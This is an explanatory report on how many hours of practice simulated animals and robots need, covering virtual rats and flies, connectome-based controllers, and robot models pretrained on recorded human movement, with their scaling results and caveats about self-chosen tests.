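One network learned four tasks by reinforcement learning: jumping over gaps in a corridor, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. It had to identify the current task from camera images. Escaping the bowl was the hardest task to learn alongside the others, so the team first trained a separate network on it and used that network to guide the shared one.

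The virtual rat ran, reared, climbed and spun. No recording of a real rat had guided it, and its movements did not match a real rat's exactly, but it galloped at the same stride frequency. This suggests that some features of an animal's gait follow from its body and do not have to be learned separately.

The simulated body is still much simpler than a real rat's. It has far fewer muscles and touch sensors, and no whiskers, hearing or sense of smell. A controller for a real rat's body would have to process much more information.

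### Copying recorded rats

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2025), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained the virtual rat on recordings of real rats. They tracked freely moving rats in three dimensions and fitted the simulated skeleton to each pose. The network then learned by motion tracking, like the humanoid controllers. At each moment, it receives the real rat's next poses and outputs the forces for the joints.

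The team had also recorded neurons in the rats' brains. The network's activity predicted the activity of those neurons better than any feature of the rats' movements did. This held in the motor cortex and in part of the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. A 2025 correction to the 2024 paper fixed a software error that had left out many neurons. The corrected analysis covers 1,788 neurons in the striatum and 1,095 in the motor cortex, and it reaches the same conclusions.

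The result is consistent with both regions computing the forces needed for an intended movement, as the network does. It does not show that the brain learned to do this in the same way, or that these regions are essential for the movements. Kawai and colleagues found in 2015 that rats could still perform a learned sequence of timed lever presses after losing their motor cortex.

The original system needed a large computing cluster. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that trains on one graphics card. Its simulated rat came within 5% of its best score after about 650 million steps, more than four times as many as ANYmal's training took. At ANYmal's 50 steps a second, that would be about 3,600 hours of practice.

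Controllers for the simulated rat needed only a few minutes of recorded movement. Zhang and colleagues trained them on between 15 seconds and 14 minutes of walking, rearing and grooming, then tested them on 673 other five-second clips. Most of the improvement came with the first four minutes of data. The simulated body typically stayed within about 7 millimetres of the recorded pose. When a controller had to follow whole sessions, 83% of its attempts lasted at least two minutes before the body strayed too far from the recording and had to restart.

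The same method worked for other bodies. A mouse's foreleg with nine muscles needed about 10 million steps to learn to reach, and a fruit fly needed 120 million to learn to walk. A roundworm needed 520 million to learn to wriggle forwards and backwards, nearly as many as the rat, although a real worm has 302 neurons and a rat's brain has about 200 million. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the worm's 95 simulated muscles made it hard to control. The amount of practice a controller needs evidently depends on the body and the training method, and the animal's brain size predicts it poorly.

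A copied skill can help with a new task. Zhang and colleagues froze the part of the rat's network that produces movements and trained a new network to send it commands. Together they learned to escape from the bowl, while a network trained from random weights failed. That failure was partly due to the set-up. The network trained from random weights succeeded when the team gave it joints that were easier to control, and Merel and colleagues' rat had learned the task without recordings.

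The recordings also limited how fast the simulated rat could run. With the skills copied from them, it had a natural gait but could not exceed about 0.6 metres per second, because the recorded rats had rarely gone faster. The network trained without recordings reached 2 metres per second, but with a jittery gait that real rats don't use.

### Walking and flying like a fruit fly

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a simulated fly with 67 body parts from microscope images of a female. Its feet can stick to surfaces, and the simulation uses a simplified formula for the forces of the air on its wings. The team trained one controller to walk and another to fly. Both receive the path the fly's body should follow and control only how the fly moves along it.

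The walking controller trained on 64 minutes of recordings. The simulated fly kept about as many feet on the ground as real flies do at each speed, and turned by taking shorter steps on the inside. Its heading was typically within 4 degrees of the real fly's. (The paper gives the typical error in position as 0.4 centimetres, which is longer than the fly and may be a slip for millimetres.)

The flight controller was trained with only 43 seconds of recordings, half of them mirror images of the other half. So little data was enough partly because the network did not have to learn to flap. A hand-built generator plays back the wing beat of a hovering fly, and the network adds small corrections and adjusts the frequency. The generator cannot keep the fly in the air by itself, but it speeds up training considerably. Its role is similar to that of the inborn spinal circuits that produce a kitten's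 gait.

Training took about a billion steps for walking and 100 million for flight. The walking controller makes 500 decisions a second and the flight controller makes 5,000, so if each step is one decision, training covered about 560 hours of walking and just under six hours of flight. A single processor core would need about five months to simulate that much walking and ten days to simulate the flight. Vaxenburg and colleagues cut the training time from weeks to days or hours by spreading the work over many processors.

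The finished walking controller is small for a neural network, with about 1.2 million weights, but not for a fly:

1.2 million weights × 2 FLOP × 500 decisions a second = 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. If each synapse performs one operation per firing, at 0.1 to 1 firings a second, the whole brain performs 5 × 10⁶ to 5 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. Shor's method for the honeybee, which allows much more computation per neuron, gives about 1.5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for the fly. The controller therefore uses about as much computation for walking as Shor's method gives for the whole brain. A smaller network might be enough, since Vaxenburg and colleagues did not search widely for the best design.

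The simulated fly has motors in place of muscles, so its control signals do not correspond to nerve signals. Its wings are rigid. The walking videos were filmed from above, so the team estimated how high the legs lifted. The flight recordings came from a larger species. Its wing-beat frequency varied by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, while the model's varied by 10 at most. The model walks with its wings locked and flies with its legs locked, and it has no controller for taking off or landing.

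The team froze the flight controller and trained a second network to steer it using a 32 × 32-pixel image from each eye. The simulated fly learned to hold its height over bumpy ground and to follow a winding trench without hitting the walls.

### Controllers built on the fly's wiring diagram

These controllers are standard networks that don't resemble a fly's brain. Since 2024, researchers have had a nearly complete map of the neurons and synapses in the brain of one adult fly, and they can use it instead of designing their own network. The map shows which neurons connect, through how many synapses, and, with less certainty, whether each connection excites or inhibits. It does not show how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs.

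For some behaviours, the wiring map alone helps predict which neurons are involved. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's whole brain, without a body, using little more than the map and one simple rule for when a neuron fires. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons take part in starting to feed.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, connected the map to Vaxenburg and colleagues' simulated fly. Each neuron holds 32 numbers. At every decision, signals from the body enter the sensory neurons, pass along the mapped connections and leave through the output neurons, which drive the joints. The connections stay fixed throughout training.

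Training fits the rest of the controller, including one network that converts the body's signals into input for the sensory neurons and another that converts the output neurons' activity into joint commands. All neurons update their numbers by the same learned rule, and a learned description of each neuron adjusts that rule. Because there is at least one fitted number for each of 140,000 neurons, training can adjust the controller in a great many ways.

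The last of these networks also has to replace a missing part of the nervous system. The map covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive its legs and wings. The model therefore leaves out the wiring most directly involved in walking. For flight, it still uses the hand-built wing-beat generator.

To test whether the real wiring helped, Jin and colleagues trained other networks the same way. One had the fly's connections shuffled at random, with each neuron keeping its number of inputs and outputs. Another had completely random connections, and a third was a standard network with more fitted numbers than the fly-wired one. The table shows how many degrees the simulated fly's direction was off.

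| Controller | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning fast at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled wiring | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Standard network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The real wiring still outperformed the alternatives when Jin and colleagues removed the synapse counts and kept only the pattern of connections. This is good evidence that the pattern itself helps control a fly's body, and it suggests that engineers could borrow part of an animal's evolved prior.

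How much practice it would save is less clear. All the networks began by imitating Vaxenburg and colleagues' trained controllers before practising by reinforcement learning. The real wiring learned to imitate in fewer updates, but training the controllers it copied had already taken as many as a billion steps of practice. A fairer test of sample efficiency would start every network without a teacher.

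The wiring also increases the compute needed to run the controller. If it uses the map's 2.7 million stronger connections, passing 32 numbers along each one four times per decision takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about 300 times what the standard walking controller needs. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their model is slower and needs more memory. A real fly avoids this problem because its neurons all work at once and are mostly silent.

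The next table compares the training of these controllers. The compute figures are upper limits for the simulation and leave out the network updates.

| Controller | Practice | Most compute possible (FLOP) | Built-in help | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual rat, 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Separate network for the bowl | Four tasks |
| Virtual rat, *MIMIC-MJX* | 650 million steps | Unknown | Up to 70 minutes of recordings | Copying walking, rearing and grooming |
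| Fly, walking | 560 simulated hours | 10¹⁸ | 64 minutes of recordings | Walking along a given path |
| Fly, flight | 6 simulated hours | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 43 seconds of recordings, wing-beat generator | Flying along a given path |
| Fly with real wiring | Unknown | Unknown | Brain map, trained controllers to copy, wing-beat generator | Walking, turning and flying |

### Machines and mice on the same task

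Copying a recorded rat, like motion tracking in humanoids, leaves out the decisions about where to go and when to stop. It also doesn't test how well the controller works after an injury. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the simulated rat's head, the controller tracked the recordings almost as well, but that is a milder disturbance than losing a leg.

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the decisions of mice and a learning program. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. The program faced a simulated version of the same arena. The mice reached the water without being caught in 86% of runs, and the program in about 80%.

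The program took direct routes and visited 21% of the arena. The mice visited 77% of it, mostly kept close to the walls, and often waited near the entrance when they could not see the robot. A mouse avoided the robot after a single blast of air, while the program typically needed several. Han and colleagues attribute this to mice's inherited caution.

Much of the difference may come from the goals of the program and the mice. The program lost one point for being caught and gained one for reaching the water, so a risky short cut could be worth taking. Mice, however, evolved among predators that could kill them. When Han and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 200 in the program's memory and made the program avoid actions with uncertain results, the overlap between its routes and the mice's rose from 21% to 86%. They had designed these changes after watching the mice, so people again supplied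 the caution that the animals had inherited.

*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) describes mice that approached a ball sooner when it appeared in a box they had already explored than when it had been there from the start. A program with a learned world model did the opposite, approaching the ball later when it appeared in a familiar box. The Curious Replay method removed most of this delay by changing which memories the program trained on.

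Tasks given to both animals and programs usually don't require the program to control a body. Han and colleagues' program did not have to control any legs. In the Mouse vs. AI competition, which *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes, a program searches for a target using images about as sharp as a mouse's vision, but it moves by setting its forward, sideways and turning speeds. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests language models on grid versions of classic rodent experiments, so a maze that mice swim through becomes a series of moves between squares. Its scores for real rodents are rough estimates from published learning curves.

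A harder test would require the controller to move an animal's body and learn its way around at the same time. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* comes closer by putting the virtual rat in mazes with moving goals, detours and shortcuts. Real mice set a high standard. In an experiment described in *Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024), mice that had explored a labyrinth learned the way to a water spout in about ten tries.

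That is about a thousand times faster than mice learn common two-choice laboratory tasks, so a mouse's sample efficiency depends heavily on the task. Finding water in a network of tunnels is close to what mice evolved to do. The count of ten tries also excludes what the mice learned while exploring, when they could make up to 2,000 decisions an hour.

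## Robot models trained on human movement

Before teaching a robot a task, robot companies train its controller on recordings of people using their hands. They want this to give the robot a head start, as exploring the labyrinth did for the mice. The largest collections hold around half a million hours, about as long as a person is awake in 86 years. After this pretraining, some robots can learn a short, simple task from a few minutes of demonstrations, and sometimes from a single demonstration.

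### What each source of data lacks

Teleoperation occupies a robot and an operator, and it tends to produce recordings from a narrow range of tasks and places, as *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) points out. Operators also move slowly, partly because they work with a delay and a poor view, according to the start-up Generalist.

Handheld grippers let people collect training data without a robot. A person does ordinary jobs with a pair of two-fingered grippers while cameras film the scene and the system records the grippers' path. This works in any kitchen or warehouse. However, because the recordings are made without a robot arm, they may include reaches or twists that a real arm can't make. They also don't show how to use individual fingers.

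Wearable devices such as gloves can record finger movements too. The wearer moves at normal speed and can feel the objects, but a glove that tracks only positions does not record touch. The wearer's hand also differs from the robot's in size, strength and number of joints.

Egocentric (first-person) video needs only a camera on someone's head, which makes it the easiest to collect in bulk, but it doesn't directly show how the hand moved in three dimensions. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate the camera's own movement and the positions of 21 points on each hand. They then converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. The estimates are noisy, so the team added 829 hours from EgoDex, a collection recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks hands more accurately.

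Until recently, public collections of such video were small. One of the larger ones, EgoVerse, has 1,362 hours from 2,087 people (*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, 2026). *OpenEgo* (Jawaid and Xiang, 2025) combined six public datasets into 1,107 hours with consistent labels, because existing collections often lacked either hand positions or descriptions of what the person was doing at each moment. NVIDIA has since released 100,000 hours, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026).

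Simulation gives an exact record of every position and force, but the forces may be wrong. Goldberg (2025) points out in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Simulators are improving, and the one Docca describes can now model cables and cloth.

### How a model learns to predict actions

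Most of these models are vision-language-action models, which learn by imitation and take camera images and an instruction in words as input. They predict a short stretch of movement at a time. Many, including Xiaomi's, start from a network already trained on images and text.

Predicting a single best movement works badly when several would do. If half the demonstrators reach around a bottle to the left and half to the right, the average of their paths hits the bottle. Flow matching, which Xiaomi and NVIDIA both use, avoids this problem. During training, it mixes the recorded action with random noise:

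mixed action = τ × recorded action + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network takes the mixed action as input and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded action. On the robot, the model starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the direction the network predicts (five steps in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*). Depending on the starting noise, the resulting path goes left or right, and seldom in between.

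A person's movements help a robot only if both are described in the same terms. Xiaomi's model represents each arm movement relative to the gripper's current position and angle, so moving forward gives the same numbers for a person and a robot. The instructions also have to match, but labelling 100,000 hours of recordings by hand would have been impractical, so the company used another AI model to describe what changed in each short clip. This took about two weeks. A further 10,000 hours of training, mostly on robot data, taught the model to control robots and follow ordinary commands.

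A model's performance depends heavily on what it is trained to predict. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model to predict people's wrist movements but not their finger movements, it did poorly on all five of their test tasks. It often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early.

A world action model predicts future video as well as actions. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 is of this type. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives the example of pushing a part into a slot, where the model predicts both how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot. Predicting video makes human video more useful, because the model can learn from how the scene changes even when the hand's exact movements are unknown. However, even a lighter version for humanoids needs 124 milliseconds for each prediction, so a faster controller has to carry out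 the movements.

### Generalist's three models

Generalist has published the longest series of results. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained copies of the model on different amounts of this data, then adapted each copy to 16 sets of tasks. Copies pretrained on more data made smaller errors on all 16 sets.

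The errors followed a scaling law, a fitted formula for how error or success changes with data, model size or computation. Generalist's scaling law is a power law, so multiplying the data by ten always reduces the error by the same percentage. The company uses it to estimate how much data a customer's task would need.

With this much data, models with a billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve. Generalist takes this as a sign that dexterity needs more computation than abstract reasoning does. But a walking controller can work with a few hundred thousand weights, so large models may be needed more because the recordings are varied than because any one movement is difficult.

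Generalist also concluded that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the amount. This is plausible, but its evidence is weak. It compared eight pretraining datasets, and the resulting prediction errors differed by no more than about 5%. It did not state the datasets' sizes, so the comparison can't show whether quality matters more than quantity.

For GEN-1, released in April 2026, the collection had grown to more than 500,000 hours. All the pretraining data came from people wearing low-cost devices. The model then used about one hour of robot data for each task to learn the task and how to control the robot's body. Generalist reports average success rates of 19% without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These averages match the results for the three tasks on which it gives a full comparison.

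| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, since both figures come from versions of GEN-0. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret because Generalist also changed its training methods and added reinforcement learning and human guidance. Failures fell from 36% to 1% although the amount of data did not quite double between the two models, so the extra recordings probably account for only part of the improvement.

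Needing only an hour of robot data per task also saves less time than it appears to. Luo and colleagues' robot arms mastered most of their tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours without any pretraining on movement, though people corrected them as they practised. If pretraining saved 1.5 hours per task, it would take more than 300,000 tasks to make up for 500,000 hours of recordings. This comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and an hour with a wearable device costs much less than an hour on a robot. Even so, pretraining on this scale makes sense only if it provides more breadth or much faster adaptation.

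GEN-1.5 adapts much faster. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, tests the model on ten tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. An operator loads a recording of one demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then attempts the task without further training. The robot succeeded 59% of the time.

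Average success rose to 83% after ten gradient steps (small adjustments to the network's weights) on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Operators could also put two demonstrations, such as unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, into the memory, and the robot would perform one after the other. In some cases, a bare-handed demonstration by a person in front of the robot's cameras was enough.

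The model sometimes found its own way to do a task. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, a robot that was given a banana instead used it to sweep the block. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data for anything similar and found no close match. The company picked these examples, though, and describes the ten test tasks as simple and short.

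### The effect of ten times more data

*EgoScale* gives a scaling law with published numbers. Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video. They then measured how well each one predicted wrist and hand movements in videos it had not seen. The results fit this formula very closely:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper says that D is the number of hours, but 20,000 hours would then give a negative error, which is impossible. The formula gives sensible values if D is in thousands of hours:

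1,000 hours: 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(1) = 0.024

10,000 hours: 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(10) ≈ 0.017

20,000 hours: 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(20) ≈ 0.015

200,000 hours: 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(200) ≈ 0.008

Each tenfold increase in data therefore lowers the error by about 0.007. This trend must slow before about 3 million hours, where the formula would give an error of zero, because people do not always move the same way in the same situation and even an excellent model would make some errors. The formula is also based on only five models, none trained on more than 20,000 hours, and Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond that.

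More pretraining data improved the robot's performance as well as reducing the model's prediction error. Zheng and colleagues adapted each model to five difficult tasks, including separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining data to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 0.32 for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, another tenfold increase would take the score just above the maximum of 1, so the gains on these tasks will have to shrink.

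Xiaomi found a similar trend. Its full dataset has more than 100,000 hours from handheld grippers, but limited computing power kept the scaling tests to about 20,000. The company tested robots on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in rooms that were new to them. The robots succeeded 26% of the time without pretraining on the gripper data, 53% after 2,500 hours of it and 75% after 20,000. All of them, including those that scored 26%, had also trained on robot data.

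The last doubling of Xiaomi's data raised the success rate by six percentage points. If every further doubling did the same, ten times more data would add about 20 points, bringing the rate to 95%. Both sets of results suggest that ten times more data would bring robots close to the top score on tasks they can already partly do. They are much weaker evidence about tasks at which the robots still fail completely.

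Larger models also helped, but less than more data did. With the same 20,000 hours of pretraining, Xiaomi's success rate was 61% for its smallest model, 75% for the middle one and 79% for the largest, which had four times as many weights as the smallest.

### GR00T 2 and the meaning of "one demonstration"

NVIDIA soon applied these findings to its GR00T models. It had trained an earlier model, GR00T N1.6, on a few thousand hours of teleoperation (NVIDIA, 2026). In April 2026 it released GR00T N1.7, which was trained on the *EgoScale* videos, and in November it presented GR00T 2. According to 易, GR00T 2 was trained on about 403,000 hours of human first-person video, 10,000 hours of gripper recordings and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In one comparison, more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

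NVIDIA then tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. The model succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations of the task, 71% with one and 95% with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and adapting the model to them took about half an hour on one graphics card.

Robots can also learn a task from demonstrations by a different body. One robot learned to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it by watching people do it. It succeeded 65% of the time, with no teleoperated examples of the task. Another robot used recordings made with a handheld gripper to learn to assemble a toy truck, and succeeded 60% of the time. Both robots still needed general movement data for their own bodies.

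Learning from one demonstration can mean quite different things. GEN-1.5 receives one recording and does no further training, while GR00T 2 adjusts its weights after each new set of demonstrations. In *EgoScale*, a robot folded shirts with an 88% success rate after "one-shot" training, which used one demonstration by the robot and 100 by people. The project's web page, NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), shows that an earlier training stage included folding towels. Without either that stage or the large-scale pretraining, the robot failed.

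The table compares the models. The adaptation column gives the data that each needed for a new task or setting.

| Model | Pretraining on movement | Waking years | Adaptation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours | 3.6 | 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task | Average score of 0.71 on five tasks |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, as tested | 20,000 hours | 3.4 | Shared robot training, none in the test rooms | 75% on four tasks |
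| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, full | Over 100,000 hours | 17 | Under 10 hours per task on average | 75% on four new tasks |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours | 46 | Data for each task | 64% on three tasks |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours | 86 | About 1 hour per task | 99% on three tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | Undisclosed | Unknown | 3 to 12 seconds, or 5 minutes | 59%, or 83%, on ten short tasks |
| GR00T 2 | 436,500 hours | 75 | Five demonstrations, under 3 minutes | 95% on 50 tasks |

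### Evolution, childhood or neither

Karpathy's description of pretraining as "crappy evolution" fits these models in one respect. A company trains such a model once, and every robot that uses it starts with the same skills, just as every foal is born with a spinal cord that can produce a walking rhythm. GEN-1.5's weights also change very little during adaptation, which suggests that the model already has most of what it needs. Generalist compares adaptation to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

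But evolution could not pass on experience in this form, because the model's five billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 10 gigabytes, about 13 times what fits in a human genome. The model also learns from detailed recordings of individual people handling particular objects, which is much more like what a child learns than what an animal inherits.

The amount of experience is also within the range of a childhood, at least for *EgoScale*. A child who kept handling objects as much as an infant does would have about 20,800 hours of practice by the age of eight, almost exactly as much as the model had. The child would be far more skilled than the robot, but the child's hours include the feel of each object and the results of the child's own mistakes. The model learned from other people's movements and had never moved a hand before its training on robots began.

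So neither comparison works very well. A closer one would be a person born with the memories of thousands of skilled adults and then given an hour to get used to an unfamiliar body. No animal learns like this, so there is no biological figure for how many hours such learning should take.

Robots can share the experience gained in pretraining, so its hours can be divided among them when counting practice. If 10,000 robots use GEN-1, its 500,000 hours of pretraining come to 50 hours each, whereas a child's practice benefits only that child. It is harder to say whether the robots have become better learners or just have more stored skills. The shirt-folding result suggests stored skills, since the robot had trained on folding towels, while a single example, the dustpan, suggests better learning. Testing pretrained robots on movements that are rare in the recordings would help settle this question.

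### The 100,000-year data gap

In August 2025, the roboticist Ken Goldberg argued that collecting enough data for general-purpose robots might take a long time. By a common estimate, the text and images used to train a large AI model would take a person about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest teleoperation dataset at the time contained about one year of recordings, which had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a comparable amount of robot data would take another 100,000 years.

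Goldberg did not think simulation or internet video would close the gap soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but extracting precise hand movements from it is very difficult. He recommended combining learning with conventional engineering so that robots could do useful jobs and collect data as they worked. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, had gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages.

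GEN-1's 500,000 hours, which equal 57 years of continuous recording, have already narrowed the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. In late 2025 Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours a week, or roughly 59 years of recordings each year. At that rate, reaching Goldberg's figure would still take 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11.

Those recordings do not meet Goldberg's definition, which requires video combined with a robot's motor commands. GEN-1's results suggest this requirement was too strict, since about an hour of robot data was enough to adapt the model to each task. *EgoScale* also shows that imprecise estimates of hand movement can be useful for pretraining if more accurate data follow.

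The 100,000-year figure is also a doubtful target. It describes how much data language models used, but robots may need a different amount, and people become skilled with their hands in a small fraction of that time. Robot models that start from a vision-language model have already benefited from much of the same text and images. Goldberg's point about reliability is more lasting. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but a business needs robots that work now, and data from one narrow job may be easier to get than data covering everything people do. The drawback is that 22 years of data from sorting packages contain little that would help a robot fold shirts.

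### Touch

A month later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a different objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, so collecting more of it will not help. Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids mainly on video of people's hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors (Fortune, 2026), and video records none of their signals.

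Supporters of the video approach point out that learning from large amounts of data has transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in these fields engineers first worked out what information a learner needed. Speech recognition programs, for example, usually divide sound into short frames and frequency bands before learning starts. These methods grew out of telephone engineers' research on how much of a voice a listener needs to hear. If dexterity depends on force and touch, a program that receives only images of moving hands lacks the information it needs.

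People with numbed fingertips are clumsy, which supports part of this argument. But cameras can evidently replace touch to some extent. Zheng and colleagues' robot took single cards from a deck, unscrewed bottle caps and used a syringe, with input from three cameras and its own joint positions. Two of the cameras were on its wrists, where they could show the fingers touching an object.

These results are evidence that robots can learn some dexterous skills from video, but they don't show that video is enough for human-level dexterity, which is what Brooks mainly doubts. He cites a list of tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or wiping peanut butter off one's hand. When *EgoScale*'s robot failed at unscrewing bottles in the one-shot test, it often lost its grip after removing the cap. This might have happened because the robot had no sense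 of touch, though there could be other causes.

The wearable devices that Generalist uses deal with part of the problem. People wearing them can feel what they are handling and adjust their movements accordingly, so the recorded movement reflects some of what they feel, but not how hard they squeeze a rigid object. Researchers have started to record touch as well. *Ego2Real* (2026) uses first-person demonstrations that combine vision and touch to teach robots two-handed tasks. The most informative experiment would be to train the same model on the same demonstrations with and without the touch signals, then test both versions on tasks where the fingers hide the point of contact.

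### Companies choose their own tasks

Nearly all of these success rates come from companies testing their own models on tasks they selected. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task it has tried, but gives detailed comparisons for only three. The rates also depend on how success is measured. Docca, writing for NVIDIA, says that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks (80%) at least once without demonstrations, but the robot succeeded in only 40% of its attempts.

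Robot models can score much lower on shared benchmarks than on their developers' own tests. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded 75% of the time on Xiaomi's four household tasks, which were all in its training data, although the rooms and objects were new. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks, its average success rate was 14%. The next best model in Xiaomi's comparison averaged 9%. Anyone who saw only the 75% figure would overestimate the model, although the simulated tasks may be harder and differ in other ways.

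General-purpose AI models make these benchmark results harder to interpret. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a model designed mainly for tasks such as programming and reasoning, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo in a test by its developer, Anthropic. That is at least three times Xiaomi's result on either of the benchmark's two measures. Much of the difficulty in such tests may therefore lie in understanding the scene and planning, which pretraining on hand movements does little to teach. But a physical robot must also react quickly. When NVIDIA used another general model, GPT-6 Astra, to control a simulated robot, each decision took an average of 18.6 seconds, which would be too slow to catch a falling cup.

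Comparisons within one company are more reliable than its headline success rates, because the robot and the tasks stay the same. The improvements from 26% to 75% at Xiaomi, from 19% to 64% with GEN-0 and from 50% to 70% with GR00T 2 are all evidence that training on recorded human movement helps. A company could still exaggerate the benefit by choosing tasks that resemble its recordings, so the size of the improvement on tasks chosen by outsiders is much less certain.

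## What the requirements imply for when capable robots arrive

Companies have made robots more capable by collecting more recordings of human movement. How soon robots match animals depends on what is scarcest, which could be data, computation, better learning methods or hardware. Computation seems the least scarce of these.

### Computation to spare

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the training compute of 26 models that control real robot arms and hands. Google's QT-Opt used 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2018. By 2025 the largest models used around 10²⁴ FLOP, and compute for the leading models had grown about 4.5-fold a year. Frontier models, the largest AI models of any kind, typically used about 100 times as much. xAI's Grok 4 used the most, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

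The 100-fold gap could be anywhere from about 20-fold to 400-fold, because Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for the robot trend spans a factor of 20. The totals include the training of any language or vision model that a robot model builds on. Training on robot data alone took much less compute. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, it took at most about 10²³ FLOP, or a five-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

Newer models have far more data but probably still use little computation by this standard. Suppose a model with five billion weights, like GEN-1.5, trains once on 500,000 hours of recordings and processes 1,000 tokens (small pieces of an image or a movement) for each second. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token:

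500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,000 tokens × 5 × 10⁹ weights × 6 FLOP ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The number of tokens is a guess, but even ten times as many would leave a thousandfold gap.

Many of the best robot models come from companies that also build much larger models. Epoch AI infers that these companies could devote more computation to robots but can't yet use it effectively, probably because they have too little robot data. This explanation rests on conversations with experts and public commentary, so it is plausible but untested.

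Xiaomi's larger models did better than its smallest one when trained on the same recordings, so extra computation helps somewhat even without extra data. But the gains were shrinking, and larger models respond more slowly. Not every company has computing power to spare, either, and a shortage limited Xiaomi's own scaling tests.

### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, using whichever robot did each one best.

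| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills, fairly reliably | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
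| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Proven commercial use | Picking and placing varied items, underwater inspection |

Robots do best at moving from place to place, because small errors seldom matter. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Robots also do well in warehouses, because owners can arrange the space to suit the robots.

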